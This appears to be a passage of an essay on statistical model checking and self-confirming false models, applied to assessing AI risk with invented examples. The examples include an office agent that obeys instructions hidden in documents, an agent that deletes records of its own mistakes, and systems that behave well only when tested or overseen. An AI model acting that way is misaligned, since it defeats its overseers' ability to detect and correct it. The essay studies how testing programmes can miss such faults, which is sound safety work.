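Gelman doesn't regard this as a defect. In a reply reproduced in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), he says that low power on some statistic only means that the model fits that dimension of the data almost automatically. On calibration, he argued in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that a p-value of 10% already has a direct meaning, namely that 10% of replicated datasets would be more extreme than the real one. That is a fair answer for someone exploring a model with graphs, but it doesn't help a safety team that has promised in advance to withdraw a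 model when p falls below 5%, because the team needs to know how often it will withdraw a good one.

The simplest solution is to fit the model to one part of the data and check it on another. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, proved that under certain conditions this gives calibrated p-values in large samples. In one example, they fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations and varied how strongly the prior held the coefficients near zero. With a loose prior, the model fitted the noise and estimated the coefficients badly. The holdout check rejected this model, but the ordinary posterior predictive check did not.

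In the incident example, an analyst could fit the model to the first five months, which had a single incident, and then check the last five. The chance that one of those months has 12 or more incidents is about four in a billion, nearly a thousand times smaller than in the ordinary check, because the bad month no longer raises the fitted rate. Fitting to the last five months and checking the first five gives a much weaker result. No month in the first five has more than one incident, which has a 1.6% chance under the model. An analyst who checked only for bursts would find nothing wrong.

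*Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) shows when a single split is enough. Given enough data, a single split will almost certainly detect the fault if the model cannot match the average value of the statistic, but the check may never become reliable if the model can. In the earlier example, the model fixed the standard deviation at 1 when the true value was 5. With the mean as the statistic and a threshold of 5%, the paper's formula gives a detection rate of about 70%, however much data the analyst collects. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the rate is practically zero. Li and Huggins propose running the check on several separate pieces of the data and examining the p-values together. This detects subtler faults in large datasets. The single split does better in small ones, though a team with ten months of incidents has little data to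 split by either method.

### Checks that don't need a hand-picked statistic

Even after splitting the data, the analyst must choose a statistic. A standard textbook example uses 66 measurements of the speed of light that Simon Newcomb made in 1882, two of which are far too low. The usual check uses the smallest measurement as its statistic and easily rejects a normal distribution. Covington and Miller (2025) object in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* that this choice appears to have come from looking at the data. An analyst who hadn't looked would have no obvious reason to choose the smallest value over the largest.

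Their alternative expresses every random quantity in the model, including the parameters, as a number between 0 and 1. For an observation, this "u-value" is roughly the percentile at which it falls under the model. If the model is right, the u-values from a single draw of the posterior are exactly independent and uniform, even though the analyst fitted the model to all the data. At a rate of 1.36 incidents a month, the seven empty months in the incident record all have u-values below 0.26, and the u-value for the month with 12 incidents is within a ten-millionth of 1.

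The analyst can then apply the same standard tests to any model. Separate tests check for extreme u-values, an uneven spread, and dependence among the u-values or between them and an outside variable such as the date. Covington and Miller tried this on 100 simulated yes-or-no trials, where each trial had an 80% chance of copying the previous one. The model assumed the trials were independent. The test for an even spread did not detect the fault (p = 0.74), because the overall proportion was right, but the test for dependence between neighbours gave a p-value of about 5 in a million. An ordinary predictive check could also find this fault if someone thought to count the switches between yes and no.

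A larger example used 8,730 answers from 1,760 adolescents about whether they smoked regularly. The first model included only each person's individual tendency to smoke. The u-values depended on the survey round and on whether the parents smoked, so Covington and Miller added both in a second model. The tendencies still didn't follow the bell curve that this model assumed. A third model with two groups of people removed the problem, and almost no one in one group ever smoked regularly during the study. The checks helped reveal a missing category of person, but the researchers came up with the idea of trying two groups.

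The u-values don't always show which part of the model is wrong. If a model assumes normal noise and the true noise has extreme outliers, the estimated spread grows to fit them, and the prior on the spread may look wrong too. A bad enough prior makes every test fail. Covington and Miller found that the largest departures usually occur in the part that is wrong, so they are a reasonable place to start looking.

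*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, which first appeared in December 2025, that also needs no rival model. The test is designed for problems in which researchers infer hidden causes from indirect measurements, such as the structure of rock from the travel times of seismic waves. Models for these problems take a lot of computation to run, the measurements are too closely related to split into independent sets, and a realistic alternative model could require new physics.

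The test compares two ways of distributing weight Q over the parameter values. The ordinary posterior minimises

−Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + D(Q‖prior),

and the "predictively oriented" posterior minimises

−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + D(Q‖prior).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between the weights and the prior. The two formulas differ only in when they take the logarithm. The first takes it before averaging, which scores each parameter value separately, and the second takes it after, which scores their combined prediction. If one value is correct, both posteriors should concentrate on it as the data accumulate. If the model is wrong, a mixture of several values may predict better than any single one, in which case the second posterior stays spread out. Grünwald and van Ommen had found that such mixtures can mislead Bayesian learning, and Liu and colleagues use the same effect as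 a sign that the model is wrong.

For the incident record, a mixture in which nine months out of ten have a rate of 0.2 and one has a rate of 12 makes the data about 150 million times more probable than the best single rate does. The method should also work on the five tests if each system's five results count as one observation. The mixture would put half its weight on a pass rate of 100% on every test and half on a pass rate of zero, which would reveal the missing common cause even if nobody had proposed it.

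Liu and colleagues decide how large a gap between the two predictions is suspicious by simulating datasets from the fitted model and measuring the gap in each. This took too much computing for their seismic example, so they compared the two posteriors by eye instead. In that example, the model estimated wave speeds in 441 cells from 256 travel times provided by sixteen sensors. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model used the right sensor positions. When it used the wrong ones, they clearly differed, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. The comparison took only twice as much computing as the ordinary analysis.

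The method assumes that observations are independent given the parameters, which a posterior predictive check doesn't require. So far it has been proven to control false alarms only for regressions that are linear in their parameters, and only under further conditions. It can also detect a problem only if some mixture of the model's own parameter values fits better. If the company had exactly one incident every month, the data would be far too regular for a Poisson process, but mixing several rates only makes the counts more variable. The test would probably miss the mismatch, while an ordinary check on the variance would detect it.

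### Does checking belong inside Bayesian reasoning?

Gelman and Shalizi place model checking outside Bayesian updating, because for a purely Bayesian reasoner the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". They don't think adding "none of the above" to the list of candidate models solves this problem. A predictive check lets the analyst reject a model without having a replacement. Three decades earlier, Box (1982) had argued similarly in *Ecumenism in statistics* that Bayes' rule takes the model as given, so criticism of the model needs a frequentist justification based on how often the model would produce data like those observed.

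Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agreed that analysts should compare data with simulations but objected to judging the fit by a p-value. He generated 50 points from a curve with a few extreme outliers and fitted a straight line. The data visibly bent upward, but a curvature statistic based on four of the points gave p = 0.116, which would not normally count as a failure. When he added a curvature term to the model, the term's 95% interval ran from 0.20 to 0.26, well away from zero. He then fitted the correct model, searched for a statistic that would reject it, and found that one measuring an apparent twist in the outliers gave p = 0.032. He concluded that after noticing a misfit, the analyst should skip the p-value, add the suspected structure to the model and estimate the larger model by Bayes' rule.

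Gelman's blog post about the exchange, *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, lists another reply from the same journal issue, by Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, whose title includes "model checking from a fully Bayesian perspective". A reader suggested in the comments that checking is really an informal version of Bayesian inference. Gelman replied that this might be a fruitful way to see it, but that it wasn't what he was doing. He doesn't compute probabilities for whole models, partly because they depend on details that hardly matter otherwise. For example, if the standard deviation of a very wide prior goes from 100 to 1,000, the estimate of a well-measured parameter barely changes, but the probability of the data under the model and the model's posterior odds both fall about tenfold.

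Kruschke is right that it is dangerous to search for a statistic that the model fails. A team that tries 20 independent statistics on a correct model, each with a 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one failure. A team can guard against this by choosing the statistics before seeing the data and adjusting the threshold for their number. He is also right that rejecting a model does not, by itself, give a decision-maker anything to use. The company in the example still needs a better model to make an estimate for next month. One candidate gives each month its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1.4 and shape 0.2. Under that model, 66% of months have no incidents, and there is a 21% chance that at least one month in ten has 12 or more.

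But Kruschke could add a term for curvature only because he had seen the curve and recognized it. The incident record is harder to interpret. The rate may vary from month to month, a single attacker may have struck twelve times, or someone may have entered a backlog of old reports all at once. The check shows that the constant-rate model is wrong before anyone knows which explanation is true, and Gelman and Shalizi are right that updating within the original list of models could never have shown this. Once someone has proposed the alternatives, Bayes' rule is a good way to weigh them. The two sides differ less in practice than in philosophy, since Gelman and Shalizi also prefer expanding a model to choosing between rivals.

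### What a model of AI risk would have to supply

A predictive check needs data that could in principle repeat. Carlsmith's chain gives a probability of about 5% for a single event, a catastrophe by 2070. It therefore gives a probability of about 95% to no catastrophe, so no stretch of years without one can count against it. Incident counts do repeat, but the process behind them changes as companies release new AI systems, and holdout checks assume that the held-out data come from the same process as the rest. If a model fitted to last year's incidents fails on this year's, its structure may have been wrong all along, or the process may have changed. Checking every month also causes false alarms. With a 5% threshold and independent data, a correct model has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. A betting score can avoid this problem.

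The model must also have a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible observation. Cotra's story about Alex has none. Alex behaves well while humans are in control, so good behaviour in tests fits the story, but it fits a harmless system just as well. Nobody can simulate test results from the story until someone adds, for example, the probability that Alex slips up in a given test. The invented cybercrime figures from the first section are closer to having a likelihood. If 2,000 attempts a year each succeed independently with a probability of 1%, there should be about 20 successes, give or take four or five, and a year with 40 would be a clear failure of the model. But the figures include only the average damage per success, so an analyst couldn't use them to check the largest loss, which may matter most to an insurer or a regulator.

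The statistic has to match the decision too. Banks, for instance, test their risk models by counting the days on which losses exceed a stated limit. If the company in the example has enough staff to handle five incidents a month, the statistic to check is how often a month has six or more. Under the fitted Poisson model, the probability of such a month is 0.47%, or about one month in 18 years. The model with a varying rate has nearly the same average, but the probability is 7.8%, or about one month a year.

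## False models that their users' choices protect

A predictive check can only use data that somebody has collected, and people usually rely on a model to decide what to collect. A company that expects phishing will monitor its email. If the real danger is an employee who sells passwords, the email records may fit the company's risk model for years. Such a model is self-confirming, meaning that it is false but its users' actions produce only data it predicts well.

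### A thousand tests for the wrong failure

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that does office work. The company's risk model contains one failure, A, in which the agent obeys a harmful instruction hidden in a document. The safety team expects this in about 2% of cases. It runs 1,000 short tests, each with a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys the instruction in 20 of them, so the model passes its predictive check.

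The model leaves out failure B, in which the agent deletes the record of its own mistakes at the end of a long job. None of the tests is long enough for B to occur, so every test result is equally probable whether B never happens or happens in 5% of long jobs. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore 1 for each test, and even a thousand tests leave the odds between them unchanged.

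If the team instead runs 100 long jobs and finds no deleted records, that result has a probability of 100% under the first hypothesis and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, under the second. The odds on the 5% rate fall to about 0.6% of their former value. The team could make room for these jobs by dropping 100 of the tests for A. The standard error of its estimate for A would rise negligibly, from 0.44 to 0.47 percentage points.

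But a team that takes its model literally will not make this trade. If the model gives B a probability of zero, it implies that a test for B would find nothing and waste money. Even slight doubt can make testing worthwhile. Suppose the team gives the 5% rate a 1% chance of being right, the agent will do 10,000 long jobs, and each deleted record costs $10,000. The expected loss is 1% × 5% × 10,000 × $10,000 = $50,000. At $100 a job, 100 tests would cost $10,000 and would almost certainly expose the fault if it existed.

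Tests for A could provide evidence about B if both failures had a common cause, such as a general tendency to ignore the company's rules. But the model would have to include that link before the tests could count as evidence about B.

### Berk-Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

Berk's theorem, by which the posterior settles on the least bad hypotheses, assumes that the learner's actions do not affect the data. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, review what happens when they do. The main concept is the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which the same two economists introduced in 2016. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the learner takes action a, Q*(·|a) the true distribution of outcomes after that action, and Q(·|a, θ) the distribution that the model predicts with its parameters set to θ. A Berk-Nash equilibrium meets two conditions:

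- The learner believes only in values of θ that minimise Σ σ(a) D(Q*(·|a) ‖ Q(·|a, θ)), the average divergence from the truth over the actions taken.
- Given that belief, no other action has a higher expected payoff than those the learner takes.

The belief fits the data as well as the model allows, and acting on the belief keeps producing the same kind of data.

A self-confirming equilibrium is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the average divergence is zero. The model perfectly predicts the results of the learner's actual choices, but its predictions about every other action can be badly wrong. No check on the learner's own data can therefore detect the model's errors, although a predictive check with enough data and a suitable statistic can detect a model that fits imperfectly.

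*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) gives the example of an artist who chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of a(a + 0.5). Average sales are (a + talent) × demand. The true values are 1 for talent and 2 for demand, so the best effort is 1, which earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. But the artist is certain of a wrong value for talent and estimates demand from sales.

An artist whose talent is 1 but who believes it is 2 finds the sales disappointing, blames weak demand and works less. True demand is 2, so at zero effort sales average (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. The artist, who expects (0 + 2) × demand, concludes that demand is 1, which would make zero effort the best choice. The forecast now matches average sales exactly, so the artist can never discover the mistake from sales and earns 2 instead of 2.5.

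An artist who assumes talent is 0, however, cannot settle on one level of effort. At effort 1, sales average 4, so the artist infers a demand of 4, which makes effort 2 look better. At effort 2, sales average 6, so the artist infers a demand of 3, which makes effort 1 look better. If the noise in sales is normal, there is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the artist estimates demand at 3.5 and chooses effort 1 80% of the time and effort 2 the rest. The artist then forecasts average sales of 3.5 at effort 1 and 7 at effort 2, but the true averages are 4 and 6. Anyone who compares forecasts with sales at each level of effort will eventually notice the mismatch.

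### Which false models survive every rival

So far the artist has had only one model, but Ba's agent also considers a rival. After every outcome, the agent computes the rival's Bayes factor against the current model, averaging the probability of the data over each model's prior. It switches to the rival when the Bayes factor passes a threshold, which must be above 1, and switches back if the factor falls below the inverse of the threshold. Ba mentions a threshold of 20, which the statisticians Kass and Raftery recommend as the standard for strong evidence.

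Ba says that a model persists if, with positive probability, the agent eventually settles on it for good. Ba's main theorem is that a model can persist against every possible rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium where someone who used only this model would, with positive probability, take only the equilibrium's actions after some date. Persistence depends a good deal on the agent's prior, and the theorem guarantees it for at least one prior.

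This condition does not depend on the threshold. If the current model keeps fitting worse than the truth, a higher threshold only delays the switch. For the artist who puts talent at 0, if sales have a standard deviation of 1, a rival that predicts sales correctly gains an average of 0.2 units of log-likelihood per period in the equilibrium described above. It therefore passes a threshold of 20 after about 15 periods and a threshold of a million after about 70. In the office example, the Bayes factor of the rival with a 5% rate for B stays at 1 through all 1,000 tests, so that rival cannot pass even the lowest threshold.

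A model that would lose to the truth would also lose to some small modification of itself, because mixing a little of the truth into each of its predictions makes it fit better. This holds only if the agent will consider changes in any direction. Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes a worker who will revise any estimate except the assumption of being at least as able as a teammate. The worker's model predicts an average performance review of 4 when the true average is 1, yet it can survive every nearby rival that keeps the assumption. A safety team that only adjusts its existing threat model may be in the same position.

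### Why entrenched priors help a model survive

An agent may abandon a model before reaching the equilibrium that would protect it. Ba's second theorem gives the condition for a model to persist against every rival, leaving aside some models in which learning can get stuck. The model's prior must put a total probability of at least 1/threshold on the parameter values that support its self-confirming equilibria. That is 5% at a threshold of 20 and 50% at a threshold of 2.

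This happens because the Bayes factor averages each model's likelihood over its prior. Suppose a model gives 2% of its prior to the one parameter value that fits the data. As the other values fail to predict the data, the model's average likelihood approaches 2% of that value's likelihood. A rival that put its whole prior on equally good predictions ends up with a Bayes factor of 50 over the model, so an agent with a threshold of 20 switches to the rival.

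A correct model can lose to a false one because its prior is wider, provided that the false model predicts whatever the agent happens to observe. Ba also advises anyone who wants to change another person's mind to propose the alternative before the belief becomes entrenched. Proposing many alternatives at once is risky, because one of them may fit the first few observations by luck. The main theorem still holds with several alternatives if the threshold is higher than their number.

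### The investor who never enters the market

In another of Ba's examples, an investor chooses each period between a safe asset and several risky ones. Each risky asset's return depends on the state of the market and on a factor specific to that asset. The investor is certain about the state of the market but may be wrong, and learns the asset-specific factors by investing.

In an invented example, a safe asset returns 2%, and each risky asset returns a shared market factor plus a specific factor between −3 and +3 points. The true market factor is 4%, and the best risky asset adds 1 point, so it returns 5%. An investor who is certain that the market factor is −2% calculates that no risky asset can return more than 1%. This investor always buys the safe asset, sees it return 2% as predicted, and never learns that 5% was available.

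An extremely optimistic model does not last as long. An investor who puts the market factor at 9% expects at least 6% from every risky asset, so he buys them, but he finds that none returns more than 5% on average. No values of the specific factors can explain this, and a slightly less optimistic model will eventually replace the original. Milder errors in either direction can survive, because the investor can attribute the difference to the specific factors of the assets he bought.

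Overestimates of AI risk can persist in the same way. If a government bans a type of AI system because its risk model rates it as very dangerous, there will be no record of how the system behaves in use. The ban may be right, but ten years without an accident would not be evidence for the risk model, since a banned system would cause no accidents even if it were harmless.

Ba's agent never runs an experiment to find out which of its models is better. It acts on its current model and switches only if the resulting data happen to favour the other one. A safety team that sees the need for such an experiment can run one.

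### Worry that fades when the data look good

An agent might protect itself by allowing for the possibility that all of its models are wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent whose worry about this depends on how well its models have explained the past. For each model q, the agent looks for a bad case p that is not too far from q:

value of an action = average over q of min over p [expected payoff under p + (1/λ) D(p‖q)].

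The second term penalises a p that differs greatly from q. A higher λ weakens this penalty, so the agent gives more weight to worse cases. Suppose a company's only model gives the release of an AI agent a 99% chance of gaining 5 and a 1% chance of losing 100, while cancelling the release gains 1 for certain. The ordinary expected payoff of the release is 3.95. The value of the release is 3.2 when λ is 0.01, so the company goes ahead, but −16 when λ is 0.05, so the company cancels.

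In Lanzani's theory, λ rises when the models explain past data badly and falls when they explain it well. An agent that is too lenient about unexplained data stops worrying, and if its behaviour settles, it is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An agent that is too demanding treats a few early surprises as proof of failure and ends up planning for the worst case. A statistically sophisticated agent judges its models by a likelihood ratio and stays between these extremes, though its behaviour may cycle. Lanzani applies this to central banks. The bank's models explain the effects of a cautious policy well, so the bank worries less and tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the effects of that policy badly, so the bank becomes cautious again.

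This is a sensible way to respond to surprises, but a self-confirming model produces no surprises. The safety team that ran 1,000 tests for A would worry less and less about B. Lanzani's claim allows for this exception. When one of the sophisticated agent's models is true, the agent avoids every long-run loss except those from self-confirming traps.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the idea to games in which players see only part of what the others do and fear that their conjectures are mistaken. These players can still settle into behaviour that never produces evidence against their conjectures. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of such outcomes, whereas greater aversion to uncertainty has no such consistent effect. This is a good reason for a safety team to seek better evidence before it adds a larger margin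 for uncertainty.

### A correct model can trap its user too

The same thing can happen when nothing is missing from the model. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) consider a decision-maker who knows that outcomes follow a straight line but must learn the line from the results of its own actions. In one example, a firm chooses its advertising effort, x, and its sales equal a baseline plus a slope times x, plus noise. The effort costs x²/2, so the best x equals the slope.

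Let the baseline and the slope both be 10. The best effort is then 10, which earns 110 − 50 = 60. A firm that believes the baseline is 26 and the slope is 8 will choose an effort of 8. It expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90 and gets 10 + 80 = 90, so it sees nothing wrong, even though it earns 58 instead of 60.

The firm can learn the slope only by varying x, but it varies x less as it becomes more confident, so it gets less and less information. Kaji and colleagues proved that if the action responds smoothly to beliefs, then under mild conditions the probability of ever learning the whole truth is zero. They expect this to apply to AI agents that make recurring decisions for a firm, because such systems typically maximise the payoff in each period.

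In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show that even a firm that values information experiments too little to learn, unless it is infinitely patient. As its belief settles, another experiment becomes too little use to justify varying its actions as much as learning requires. The proofs assume a stable, linear world with normally distributed noise, in which all relevant data come from the firm's own actions. Outside data or compulsory experiments could change the result.

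This is a parameter error, but more data will correct it only if somebody changes x. A team in this position could spend a long time looking for a missing hypothesis when it only needs to vary something it has always held fixed.

### Data that exist but go unread

Sometimes the data that would expose a false model exist, but nobody looks at them. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein call this channelled attention. In their theory, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) summarise it in *Which misspecifications persist?*, people notice only the events that matter to their payoffs according to their current model. They may give up the model if it gives the wrong probability for one of those events, but any other error can last, even if their actions don't affect the data. A safety team would be in this situation if it logged everything its AI agent did but read only the transcripts that a filter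 for failure A picked out.

The best-known example is the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the continent since 1978, but NASA had not announced a fall. According to a story repeated in many books and lectures, its software had thrown out the low readings because the programmers considered them impossible.

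Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, NASA scientists who worked on the satellite data, dispute this. They have written that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but did not discard them. (A Dobson unit measures the ozone overhead, and about 300 is a typical value.) By their account, the team noticed the many flags over Antarctica in 1984 and checked them against a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300. The ground readings turned out to be wrong, but the discrepancy delayed the announcement.

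The original measurements survived, because NASA later used them to map the hole, but that doesn't settle what the software did with the low values. The team's account comes from people who handled the data, though they also had a reputation to defend. If their account is right, the ozone hole is a weaker example of filtering than the popular story suggests, and a better example of how hard it is to interpret a flag. A model can become self-confirming if its software discards "impossible" values. If the software flags them instead, people can still find the anomaly, but they have to count the flags and compare the flagged values with a reliable second measurement.

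### Listing what the programme could never observe

A safety team can look for this problem without new statistics. For each harm that would matter, the team asks whether its current programme could produce any result that would be more likely if the harm were real. In the office example, the list for failure B might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Source of data | Chance of a warning if B never happens | Chance of a warning if B happens in 5% of long jobs |
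|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short tests for A | 0% | 0% |
| Transcripts selected by a filter for A | 0% | 0% |
| Customer complaints about missing records | 10% | 12% |
| 100 long jobs, with a separate copy of the records | 0% | 99.4% |

The first two sources provide no evidence about B, and the complaints provide hardly any. The team should therefore set aside part of its budget beforehand for observations of the last kind. It can't use the model under test to make this choice, because the model may assign those observations no value. The team could spend some of the money on reading transcripts chosen at random, without the filter, and some on varying conditions that the company normally keeps the same, such as the length of a job or the tools available to the agent.

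Outsiders can help expose a false model if they act differently from its users. Fudenberg and Lanzani study a population in which each generation learns from the previous one's data and models that lead to better payoffs spread. In some equilibria, a few people with a new model gain nothing themselves, but their unusual actions produce evidence that leads the others to change course. The results also suggest that a closed group of people with similar preferences is more likely to keep a false model. In their theory, however, a self-confirming equilibrium resists every new model, because none can fit the existing data better. A company may therefore learn little by inviting outside experts to comment on its existing test results, and would do better to let them design and run their own tests.

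### When the missing experiment is too dangerous

Some observations are too dangerous to make. Nobody should give an AI system control of a power grid to find out whether the system would misuse it. The pessimistic investor could have risked a small sum, but some harms can't be risked on a small scale. An experiment that might cause the catastrophe is worse than remaining ignorant.

A team can often run a safer substitute, such as a simulated grid, a weaker system or a real system with fake credentials. The substitute may provide much less evidence, because a capable system could recognise the test and behave well. Suppose a dangerous system would misbehave in 5% of real cases but only 0.5% of simulated ones. A hundred simulations without misbehaviour would then multiply the odds that the system is dangerous by 0.61, whereas a hundred such real cases would multiply them by 0.006. Matching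 that reduction would take about 1,000 simulations. If the system recognised every simulation and behaved well, running more of them would provide no further evidence of safety.

So the team also has to estimate how often the harm would appear in the substitute if the danger were real, and test that estimate where it can. For example, it could train a harmless model to misbehave under known conditions and measure how often the misbehavior appears in the simulation. If every safe experiment would give the same results whether or not the danger is real, the estimate rests on the team's prior beliefs, and the team should say so to whoever approves the system.

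## Dangers missing from the list

A safety team can test for a danger only after somebody has thought of it. Some dangers are on nobody's list, but the team has to tell a decision-maker how likely a catastrophe is. It must therefore decide how much probability to assign to dangers nobody has thought of.

### The chance that the safety argument is flawed

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

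P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A). Say that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation inside the report would make almost no difference.

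Doubt about the argument raises a tiny estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher, and lowers a very high one, because almost any other would be lower. If a model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 90% but has a 10% chance of being wrong in kind, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total is 81.5%. For estimates in between, the correction can go either way. With a 20% chance that the six-step chain behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate is wrong in kind, the total falls to 4.4% if the risk in that case is 2%, and rises to 8% if it is 20%.

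The hardest number to find is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people are alive, the risk must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. The lack of such an argument is a good reason to ask for more work, but it isn't evidence that the risk was higher, since people often give bad arguments for true conclusions.

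### How often arguments fail

Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong roughly 1 to 2% of the times they give a drug. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

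None of these figures measures how often a risk assessment reaches the wrong conclusion. Rounding errors rarely change a conclusion, and retractions leave out flaws that nobody notices. Still, the figures make an estimate of a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw look reasonable, and an estimate of one in a million very hard to defend.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis for an earlier American collider put the risk of turning the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it. They corrected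 for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

The legal scholar Johnson (2017) recounts a similar history for the Geneva collider in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this one might, under certain assumptions. In 2003, a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, answered that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this the next year. A new analysis in 2008 relied partly on observations of old stars, which dangerous black holes would already have destroyed. Johnson suspects that the physicists were defending a conclusion they had already reached. They may have been, but the history also fits a conclusion that was right all along. In both collider cases,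 the conclusion survived even though the argument for it failed, which is why the formula needs P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

Using several independent safety arguments reduces the chance that all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both depend on a premise that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 2,000. Several arguments for the safety of an AI system could easily share a premise, such as that the system performed as well as it could in the tests.

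### Would this prohibit everything?

Critics worried that the formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end it, and the expected losses cancel out.

Johnson rejects a similar attempt to make the worry look silly. A physicist told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the collider would make dragons that might eat us, since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some chance of happening. The critics had described a specific mechanism that established theorists had proposed, rather than a general chance of anything, and asked whether anyone could rule out the harm.

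This answer works for pencils and dragons. It is less helpful when both choices carry plausible dangers, such as when a government is deciding whether to delay an AI system that might help stop a pandemic. The argument for delay can also be flawed, and the same formula applies to it.

It also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper, as they acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

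### Why the catch-all makes no definite prediction

An analyst who adds the catch-all hypothesis to the list to cover unknown dangers can't update its probability like the others, because Bayes' rule needs a likelihood and "something else" doesn't have a definite one. In the earlier example, an AI agent succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts when the analysts had listed only success rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The catch-all includes a rate of 0.5, which makes that result much more probable than 0.6 does, and a rate of 0.01, which makes it practically impossible. It also includes agents that improve with practice. The likelihood of the catch-all is a weighted average over all of these possibilities, and nobody can assign weights to theories that nobody has formulated.

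Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, concluded in 1970 that scientists should keep a catch-all on the list but give it no numerical probability. In 1992 the philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking some of its probability. He worried that too little would be left for later theories. If the catch-all starts at 20% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth theory starts with only 0.6%, however good it is.

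*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turns Shimony's advice into a method called open-minded Bayesianism. The catch-all gets an unspecified probability τ, and each listed hypothesis gets 1 − τ times the probability it would have if the list were complete. The factor 1 − τ cancels out when two listed hypotheses are compared, so the analyst can still say how many times more probable one is than the other. The reserve can't run low, because τ has no specified value. But the analyst can no longer give the absolute probability of anything on the list. A safety team using this method can report that the risk would be 2% if its list were complete, which is P(X | A) in the earlier formula, but it can't report P(X).

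### Giving a new hypothesis its probability

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the method with a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for the careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for the careless one. If she first thought the two equally likely, ordinary updating makes carelessness over three million times more probable. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

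Ordinary updating would leave this unlisted hypothesis at zero probability, but the open-minded inspector takes it out of the catch-all, gives it the prior it would have had at the start, and applies the old evidence to it. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. If she had initially thought contamination a thousand times less likely than carelessness, the final odds would be only about 3 to 1 in favor of contamination.

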